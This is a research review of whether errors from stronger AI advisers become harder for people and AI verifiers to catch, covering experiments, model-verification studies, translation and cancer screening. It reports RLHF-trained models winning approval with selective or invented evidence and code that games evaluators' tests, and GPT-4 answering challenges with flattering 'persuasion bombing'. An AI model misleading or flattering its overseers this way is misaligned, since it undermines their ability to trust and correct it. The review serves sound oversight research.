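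In some experiments, researchers deliberately make the adviser give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

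Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their experiments, using a chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback after each answer did not, in combination, eliminate cognitive surrender.

According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, participants in the Wharton research accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. This figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, because some of those who accepted a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. Good advice added 25 points to accuracy, so people working alone must have got at least a quarter of the puzzles wrong. The 15-point fall in accuracy is a better guide to the harm.

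Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used an AI adviser that was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. People could always decline to answer. In one experiment, 44% of responses were "I don't know" when people had no AI, compared with 3% when they could ask for its advice. In another, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with the AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

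Financial incentives helped a little. In a later experiment, people gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to decline unless the chance of being right was above 50%. With AI advice available, people were right 16% of the time but declined 8% of the questions, whereas without AI they declined 41%.

The advice in this study was highly contrived. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that people seldom describe online and a model that got them wrong. In one experiment, they replaced the model's live answers with wrong answers prepared in advance. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The researchers had a good reason to use wrong advice, since following a reliable adviser is sensible and doesn't show that someone has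 stopped thinking. But the results are weak evidence of how often people are misled in practice.

They also concern checking in which the answer itself contains no evidence of an error. A person who hasn't seen the film can't tell from an answer such as "green" that it is wrong, and can only recognise that the model might get such a question wrong. Someone who reviews a contract or a computer program has more evidence to examine.

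### Teams that were seldom misled

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found much less overreliance. They ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer.

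The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. When a team started with the right answer, it switched to a wrong one from an AI in only 1.7% of cases. Teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a right one.

These players had several advantages over the raters in the other experiments. They were experts, discussed each answer, had seen their AI teammates make mistakes, and committed to an answer before seeing any advice. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

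The 1.7% figure also includes many cases in which the AIs supported the team's correct answer and so could not have misled it. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams that had the right answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time. When a team started out wrong and one AI repeated its mistake, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A second adviser can therefore make an error harder to correct if it makes the same error.

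Few of the teams' remaining mistakes came from switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Such switches occurred on only about 0.7% of all questions (1.7% of 42.8%), while the final answer was wrong on 18.3%. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or little confidence in one. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. The experiment shows that knowledgeable people can hold on to a correct answer, but not that they can spot a wrong one when they don't know the answer themselves.

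### Training that makes errors more convincing

Training may make errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers collected answers from before and after this training and gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

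The training made people more likely to believe the model's answers were right, but it did not make the model better at the tasks. They accepted 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers to questions about long texts, and 18 points more of the wrong computer programs. After training, the model sometimes backed wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

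This is strong evidence that errors can become more plausible without becoming rarer. The share of errors that people caught fell by 24 and 18 percentage points while the error rate stayed about the same, so people missed more errors. This evidence does not show what happens when training also removes most of the errors.

Results from Gor and colleagues' tournaments suggest why training on human approval might have this effect. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated wording from the question, but coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs that an AI was right. If raters reward the same surface features, a model can earn higher ratings without giving better answers.

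In the *Nature* article *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) described another way wrong answers can multiply. They compared earlier and later models from several families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer, while later ones more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. People who checked the answers frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. At every level of difficulty, including the easiest, the models made some errors and people could not be relied on to spot them.

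People don't need to check an answer of "I don't know", so they have more to check when a model stops giving it. Developers have shown with later models that they can reverse this trend. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI compared two small models on factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%.

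Later experiments by Jain, Xu and Shi and their colleagues used finished models, so they cannot show whether training made the errors more convincing. They do confirm that a model's arguments can lead people away from correct answers they would have reached alone.

### When a challenge meets an argument

A reviewer who suspects an error will often ask the model about it, but the model's reply may persuade the reviewer that the original answer was right. When Boston Consulting Group professionals challenged GPT-4's answers in the Harvard study, it responded with flattery and other persuasion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". The consultants all used GPT-4, so the study cannot show whether more accurate models are more or less likely to admit mistakes.

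People may also be swayed without any back-and-forth. One question in Shi and colleagues' deception test concerned a trading agent that had received insider tips and disclosed them in its report to a manager. The three people who worked alone correctly said that the report was not deceptive. The three who saw candidate answers all said that it was, but with less confidence, which a record of their answers alone would not have shown.

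In another case, the question was which Danish film director was born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini answered correctly when working alone. As an assistant, it suggested different intermediate facts to three raters, who arrived at three different wrong directors. In one session, the correct name came up in the first round, but the next round included arguments against it.

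Jain and colleagues tried to prevent overreliance by showing people two versions of the fact-checker's output, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This avoided overreliance, but people were no more accurate than without assistance. The two arguments may have cancelled each other out, or people may have ignored both.

Discussion with an AI can also work well. Teams studied by Gor and colleagues found the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor their AI teammates had it at first. Team members could talk to other people and reject the AI's answers, so persuasion by one model hindered them less.

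### Separating rarity from plausibility

None of these experiments tests people with an adviser whose errors are truly rare.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | nearly all | access to advice, payment |
| Xu and colleagues | 62% | form of assistance |
| Gor and colleagues | 41% | teams chose their own AI teammates |
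| Jain and colleagues | 40% | form of assistance |
| Shi and colleagues | 35–37% | form of assistance |

Shaw and Nave randomised whether the chatbot was right or wrong on a given puzzle. This design shows how a wrong answer affects the person who receives it, but not how people treat an adviser that has been right for months. The studies of displays have the same limitation because they compare a model's right and wrong answers. Wen and colleagues changed how convincing the errors were while the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

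*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the adviser's accuracy. Its 577 participants each saw ten diagrams that an AI had tried to draw, with errors in one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, where a success earned 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

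People therefore relied more on a more accurate AI, but their bids changed surprisingly little. If they had expected the AI to keep succeeding at the same rate and had cared only about average winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. But they had to write the AI's instructions themselves, so they may also have doubted their own ability. They were not asked to find errors in the new diagrams. Dell'Acqua also varied the AI's quality in an experiment with recruiters and found that they made less effort with the better AI, but less effort does not necessarily mean that they caught a smaller share of its errors.

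To separate the two causes, an experimenter could run the test outlined earlier, with errors from an older and a newer model, and show some reviewers errors in 20% of answers and others in 2%. Mixing each model's errors with its own correct answers would keep style from giving them away. The catch rates might look like this:

| Source of the errors | Errors in 20% of answers | Errors in 2% of answers |
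|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 65% |
| Newer model, if the effects add up | 60% | 45% |
| Newer model, if they reinforce each other | 60% | 25% |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of rarity, and comparing the older and newer models would show the effect of plausibility. If the two effects reinforce each other, separate experiments on each will underestimate how many errors people miss when both change at once.

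An 80% chance of detecting the additional 20-point drop in the last row requires about 160 errors in each of the four groups, by the standard sample-size formula. That means 800 answers in each of the two groups with a 20% error rate and 8,000 in each of the two with a 2% rate, or 17,600 judgements in total. Shi and colleagues collected twice that number, so the experiment is feasible, although it would need to be larger if reviewers vary widely in skill or some errors are much harder to detect than others. With an error rate of 0.2%, each low-rate group would need 80,000 answers.

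## Tests of AI models that check other models

When one AI model checks another, researchers can isolate how much the persuasiveness of an error affects whether it is caught. The checker does not tire, and if it judges each answer separately, the adviser's past accuracy cannot affect its judgment. Researchers can also use the same checker on errors from weaker and stronger advisers. If it catches fewer of the stronger adviser's errors, the difference must come from the answers. The result applies directly to AI checkers but only by analogy to people, who may notice different things.

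### One checker, fifteen advisers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight of mathematics, one of college-level knowledge and three of reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. A model acting as verifier saw the problem and one solution, but not the right answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

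Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison of catch rates would mix the effect of convincing errors with the effect of hard problems. The researchers therefore compared catch rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they drew one wrong solution per model, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. In all three subject areas, nearly all the verifiers tended to reject a smaller share of wrong solutions when stronger models wrote them.

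This pair may exaggerate the effect, because the verifier and the stronger adviser both come from Alibaba's Qwen family and may be prone to the same mistakes. But the decline also appeared with verifiers from other families. Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause, since a verifier would be right to accept a correct solution that the key marks as wrong. However, this would explain the whole drop only if about three-quarters of the stronger model's apparent errors were actually correct solutions.

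When the catch rate falls from 68% to 17%, the share of errors missed rises from 32% to 83%. The total number of missed errors then falls only if the stronger adviser makes less than 39% as many errors as the weaker one. Cutting errors from 40 to 10 per 100 answers reduces missed errors from about 13 to 8, but cutting them from 20 to 10 increases missed errors from about 6 to 8.

Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of advisers before and after another model checked their solutions. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Google's Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it judged wrong, the larger model's lead shrank to 2.5 points. For most pairs, checking removed between 30% and 50% of the stronger model's lead, so the stronger model usually remained the better choice.

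### Why stronger models' errors get through

In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task was to find the probability that the sum is even. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly classified 2 plus an odd prime as odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and gave a probability of 100%. The verifier detected the contradiction. Stronger models more often overlook a case early on and reason consistently from there, which leaves no contradiction to detect.

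To test this explanation on a larger scale, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong solutions for three surface faults: contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These faults were less common in solutions written by more capable models. This result fits the explanation, but it relies on GPT-4.1-mini's judgement and does not show that removing such faults from a given solution would make verifiers accept it.

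Verifiers also accepted more of the stronger models' correct solutions, so they may simply have been more willing to accept anything that looked competent. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the weaker model's correct solutions. Greater willingness alone could explain the drop from 68% to 17% only if the verifier wrongly rejected about 0.3% of the stronger model's correct solutions. If greater willingness does explain the drop, a stricter threshold would catch many of the missed errors.

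### When the checker improves too

An organisation that buys a better adviser can also buy a better checker. In general, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking solutions, but the relationship varied with the difficulty of the problems. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with solving ability. On hard ones, it levelled off at a balanced accuracy (the average of the catch rate and the share of correct solutions accepted) of about 65%. On the easiest problems, two models that both solved nearly all of them still differed by about 10 points as checkers.

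A better checker helped least when the adviser was strongest. GPT-4o was clearly better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at checking weak models' solutions, but its advantage was smaller for strong models' solutions. In the tests of reasoning in ordinary language, both checkers rejected fewer than half of the strongest model's wrong solutions, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

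Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which causes false alarms when their own answer is wrong. In one case, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected a solution that correctly gave 1/3. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct solutions came from a mistake in its own working. If people give a better adviser harder problems, its verifier may therefore raise more false alarms as well as miss more errors.

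The decline in catch rates persisted with two verifiers that reason at length before answering, although it seems to have been less steep. It also persisted with a 235-billion-parameter model and with three different sets of instructions, including one that told the verifier to solve the problem first. All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Current models solve far more of the same problems, so a new test would need harder problems with known answers. Nusrat's test of medical calculations shows that some models from 2026 check very well, but it used planted errors, so it cannot show how well such models catch one another's real mistakes.

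### A case where more errors escaped

An older test allows a comparison between AI checkers and people. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) collected 900 answers from GPT-4 and the weaker Llama 2 70B. The models had to write mathematics problems to a specification, check claims against evidence, and decide whether questions were answerable. Experts labelled the errors and found, on average, at least one in 81% of Llama 2's answers and 62% of GPT-4's.

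The researchers then tested 12 models as checkers, and had experts judge 35 answers for each task and adviser. The last two columns combine the catch rates with each adviser's error rate:

| Checker | Llama 2's errors caught | GPT-4's errors caught | Escaped per 100 Llama 2 answers | Escaped per 100 GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 99% | 88% | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-4, later version | 68% | 28% | 26 | 45 |
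| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 34% | 49 | 41 |

With experts as checkers, more errors would go undetected with the better adviser than with the weaker one. This is expected when accuracy improves modestly and checkers already caught nearly all of the weaker adviser's errors. But the experts' figures rest on only about eight missed errors from GPT-4 and one from Llama 2, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which GPT-4 often fails.

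GPT-4's poor result on its own errors may reflect blind spots shared by two versions of the same model. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the checker, the total fell, and the catch rate was lower for GPT-4's errors on only one of the three tasks. Among the 12 models, those that users rated more highly tended to be more cautious checkers of GPT-4's answers. They were right more often when they flagged an error, but they caught fewer errors.

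### Models that make the same mistake

A verifier that solves the problem itself will miss the adviser's error if it reaches the same wrong answer. Suppose the verifier also fails on a share *s* of the questions the adviser gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the adviser on a share *a* of those shared failures. It then misses *s* × *a* of the adviser's errors. If *s* is 60%, the verifier misses 20% of the errors when *a* is one-third, and 36% when *a* is 60%. The correlation *φ* that Shi and colleagues used for people and models depends on *s* but not on *a*.

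In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured *a* using two public leaderboards that record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

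Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises predicted agreement by only about five percentage points. The researchers found a similar trend when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

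Models bought from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the two models.

Part of this agreement has a harmless explanation. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random. Errors in the answer key could also help explain why agreement rises with accuracy. If the key is wrong on 3% of a test's questions, those questions can account for up to 10% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, and up to 30% for one that scores 90%. Accurate models would tend to agree on these questions because they would all give the correct answer.

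Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks at random using its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, two models that are each right 90% of the time have an expected agreement of 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 81%. If they agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is 0.46. Two models that are each right 60% of the time have about the same similarity if they agree on 69%.

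The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more similar on both sets of questions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

The researchers also asked nine models to judge 39 other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. This held after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65.

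The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from the more capable Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. If they did no better without the options, the judge accepted at least about half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least about a third of Llama's. A stronger but less similar adviser may therefore make errors that are easier for a particular checker to catch, so Zhou and colleagues' results for a single pair of models should not be read as the effect of ability alone.

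Voting among models does little to correct mistakes they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

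### Random and systematic errors

These studies compare one model's answers with another's. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead compared a model's answers with its own by asking the same question at least 30 times. They divided error into bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean variance as a share of total error, which is roughly the share of errors that are random rather than systematic.

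Researchers tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. A smaller share of their errors was random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. In separate tests, which included models from Anthropic and OpenAI, errors were more often random on questions that took models longer to reason through.

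Errors can become more random and more alike at the same time. The invented figures below show how.

| Errors per 100 hard questions | Random | Systematic, only this model | Systematic, shared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Newer model | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The proportion of errors that are random doubles from 25% to 50%, while the proportion of systematic errors that are shared doubles from 40% to 80%. The number of shared errors still falls from six to four. Hägele and colleagues describe their findings as complementary to those on correlated errors.

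The distinction matters because repeated sampling exposes random errors but can miss consistent ones. If a model gets a question wrong 30% of the time, three separate attempts will all be wrong less than 3% of the time, and disagreement between them warns of a possible error. If it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all three attempts will agree on that answer in 86% of cases, and the agreement looks like confirmation. When the researchers averaged repeated answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change.

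In the invented example, repeated sampling could expose five of the newer model's ten errors, and a different model could expose one more. The models agree on the remaining four. An adviser that takes actions is harder to check this way because it often cannot undo a step and try again.

In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026) bases an economic model of liability on the assumption that progress removes random errors faster than shared ones, and cites Kim and colleagues in support. But their study did not separate random from systematic errors. Hägele and colleagues' results are compatible with Bauer's assumption on easy questions but give reason to doubt it on hard ones.

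### Training a model to find hidden bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would receive high ratings.

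CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. By a rough extrapolation, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much computing power for initial training to get as much improvement from model size alone as it got from specialised training.

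The models also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found more problems than contractors working alone, but no more than CriticGPT by itself. They included fewer false problems than CriticGPT did. OpenAI reported that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

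In a further test, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. CriticGPT did find errors that people had missed, but for each flagged answer that received a substantially lower rating, about three did not.

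McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and did not vary ChatGPT's accuracy. Their study shows that people and models can catch errors a first reviewer missed, but not whether they can still do so as the adviser becomes more accurate.

### A hundred errors planted in research papers

A more recent test, reported in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), used longer documents. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review the papers. Some of the systems were the same model with different settings. An AI judge decided whether the systems' comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked the results.

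| System | Errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |
| All 11 systems together | 93 | 3,641, including duplicates |

The 71% is not an estimate of the share of errors GPT-5.5 would catch in ordinary papers. The models caught Litvak's first set of planted errors too easily, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. He also did not measure false alarms. The original papers had flaws of their own, so a comment that matches no planted error may still be right. Checking this would require reading more than 50 comments per paper from the best system alone.

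Running the same model three times found no additional errors, which suggests that its misses were mostly systematic. Adding different models helped much more, and the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors. However, the systems still tended to miss the same errors. If GPT-5.5, Sonnet, Refine.ink and Gemini 3.1 Pro had missed errors independently, those four alone would have left about three undetected, but all 11 systems together left seven.

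All seven were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed the details of the study's advance registration from one paper, along with a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers ran several analyses and published only the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems did.

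## Evidence from systems in use

Litvak planted 100 errors, so he knew about the seven that none of the AI reviewers found. In everyday work, nobody has a complete list of the errors. Researchers can sometimes make one afterwards by having an expert review a tool's output or by waiting until missed errors cause trouble. In a few cases, they have done this for both an older and a newer generation of the same tool. Of these tools, translation software is the most similar to an improving AI adviser.

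### Statistical and neural translation

Statistical translation software builds sentences from words and phrases matched in existing translations, and the result is often clumsy. Neural software, which Google introduced in 2016, usually writes more natural sentences. For *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) asked 28 Japanese students to correct Google's neural translation of part of an English Wikipedia article about Steve Jobs. Forty-three similar students had corrected Google's statistical translation of the same text in 2014.

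| | Statistical (2014) | Neural (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before correction | 43 | 27 |
| Major errors before correction | 31 | 10 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left, average per student | 6.9 | 3.2 |

Students corrected a smaller share of the neural system's major errors, but they left fewer than half as many in the finished text. The neural system made just ten major errors, so these students would have left more than the students of 2014 only if they had corrected less than 31% of them.

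The neural translation had 21 fewer major errors, and students corrected 17.3 fewer. On balance, students would have corrected about 82% of the errors that disappeared, compared with 68% of those that remained. This is the positive covariance that lowers the catch rate when developers remove mostly easy errors.

Yamada attributes the pattern to the kinds of error each system made. The statistical system left words untranslated, translated too literally and made grammatical mistakes, all of which are easy to see. The neural system's errors were distributed much like those in the students' own translations, where the most common error was getting the meaning wrong. A student who would have misread a phrase is unlikely to notice when the software mistranslates it in the same way.

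Two sentences caused over half of the errors that students left in the neural version. In one, the head of Apple "turned to" another company for an operating system, and the software wrote that he had moved there. Students changed this sentence less than average, so most probably saw nothing wrong. In the other, someone was "credited" as a film's executive producer, and the software translated "credited" as a verb for becoming a member. Students changed this sentence more than average, but some replaced the verb with another wrong one, meaning "invested". The 68% therefore includes both errors that students didn't notice and errors they noticed but didn't fix.

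The same two sentences had also caused the most trouble in 2014. Two others that had caused many errors then no longer did, because the neural system translated them correctly. At least part of the lower correction rate therefore came from old difficulties that remained, rather than from errors of a more deceptive kind.

The two experiments differed in more than the software. The students were different, and most or all came from different universities. They worked at home and had a week for the whole assignment, so nobody controlled how long they spent on the corrections. Japanese media had greeted Google's neural system with headlines about a "shock", which may have made the later group more trusting. Individual students corrected from about 40% to 90% of major errors in both years, and Yamada concludes that the difference in correction rates between the years was not statistically significant.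 The fall in the number of errors left is much larger, but it was measured on only one text of 486 words.

Research with other editors fits the explanation. Yamada cites a study of English-to-Italian translation in which editors corrected 85% of the software's errors. They fixed many of the errors that made the text read badly, but left a relatively high number of errors in meaning.

Neural software also gave professional translators better drafts. *Evaluating MT for Massive Open Online Courses* (Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues) had them compare translations of course materials from English into German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian. They preferred the neural versions and found fewer errors in them overall. However, *A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators* (Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues, 2017) reports mixed results for omissions, additions and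 mistranslations. Far fewer sentences needed editing, but the editing of whole documents did not improve significantly, possibly because the sentences that still needed work took longer to correct.

These studies count errors but don't measure how convincing each one is. In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) looked for translations that read well but had the wrong meaning. They built 18 statistical and 18 neural systems to translate six languages into English and tested them on transcripts of talks. One neural system translated a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young as "i'm afraid i'm not going to have to go to bed".

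Every system produced fluent mistranslations less than 2% of the time, but neural systems consistently produced more of them than statistical systems of similar overall quality. Better neural systems produced fewer than worse ones. For example, a general-purpose system produced fewer after extra training on talks. An organisation that replaces its AI adviser with a different type of system may therefore see a change in errors that it would not see after an ordinary update.

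A program judged fluency in this study, and when it called a sentence fluent, human raters agreed only about 61% of the time, so the true rates are probably lower still. Martindale and colleagues did not test whether the sentences fooled anyone. The students in Yamada's experiment had the English text beside the translation, but people who don't know the source language can go only by how likely the translation seems to be right, as Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) point out in *Machine Translation Believability*. A fluent mistranslation may show them no sign of an error.

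### Spelling checkers

Spelling software provides a comparison over a longer period. In *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life* (2008), Andrea and Karen Lunsford compared the errors in 877 papers by American college students with those in a similar study from the 1980s. In the earlier study, spelling mistakes far outnumbered every other kind of error. Two decades later they made up only about 6.5% of errors, and the most common error was a wrong word. The Lunsfords suspected that spelling checkers had caused some of the wrong-word errors by suggesting a correctly spelled word that the student had not meant.

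Anyone who can spell can notice a misspelling, but noticing a wrong word requires following the meaning. Like neural translation, the software removed the errors that readers would have noticed most easily. A larger share of wrong words does not by itself mean that there were more of them, because removing spelling mistakes raises the share of every other kind of error. The papers had also become more than twice as long on average, and teachers now set more arguments and research papers and fewer personal stories, so students have more chances to use an unfamiliar word wrongly.

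In *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?* (2005), Dennis Galletta and colleagues asked people to proofread a business letter with a word processor's checker switched on or off. The letter contained errors that the software would not mark. People with strong verbal skills overlooked more of these when the checker was on, and so lost much of their advantage over weaker readers. Since the unmarked errors were equally hard to see in both conditions, the extra misses came from a change in how these people looked for them.

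The two studies therefore illustrate different mechanisms, and neither measures the harm from errors. A letter with a dozen fewer misspellings and one more wrong word may well be better, unless the wrong word misstates the price.

### Cancers missed at screening

Breast screening comes closer to counting harm, because a missed cancer is usually discovered later. An interval cancer is one that causes symptoms after a clear screening result and before the next planned screening. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, while others grew too late or could not be seen on the image. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis.

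The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and supported the radiologists as they read. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

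Using AI could also have let more cancers through, because scans with a low score had one reader instead of two. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), showed no sign of this. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

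The detection percentages make the benefit look larger than the count of missed cancers does. The share of cancers that screening missed fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, while the number of interval cancers fell by only about an eighth. The share fell more because screening with AI found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, which increased the total from which the share is calculated. These detection rates and percentages imply about 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.78 without, so the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women came with only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers.

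The others might have been found at a later screening or, in some cases, never have caused symptoms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* suggests that the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. The gain did not come with a higher rate of false alarms. In the trial's interim analysis of 80,033 participants, 1.5% of women in each group had a false-positive result, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

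The final results suggest that the cancers radiologists missed when using AI were not the most dangerous ones. If they had been, harm could have risen even as the number of missed cancers fell.

| Interval cancers | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Large | 38 | 48 |
| Of an aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |

Aggressive subtypes made up about 52% of interval cancers with AI and 63% without. The numbers are too small to show that the missed cancers became milder, but nothing indicates that the average missed cancer became more harmful.

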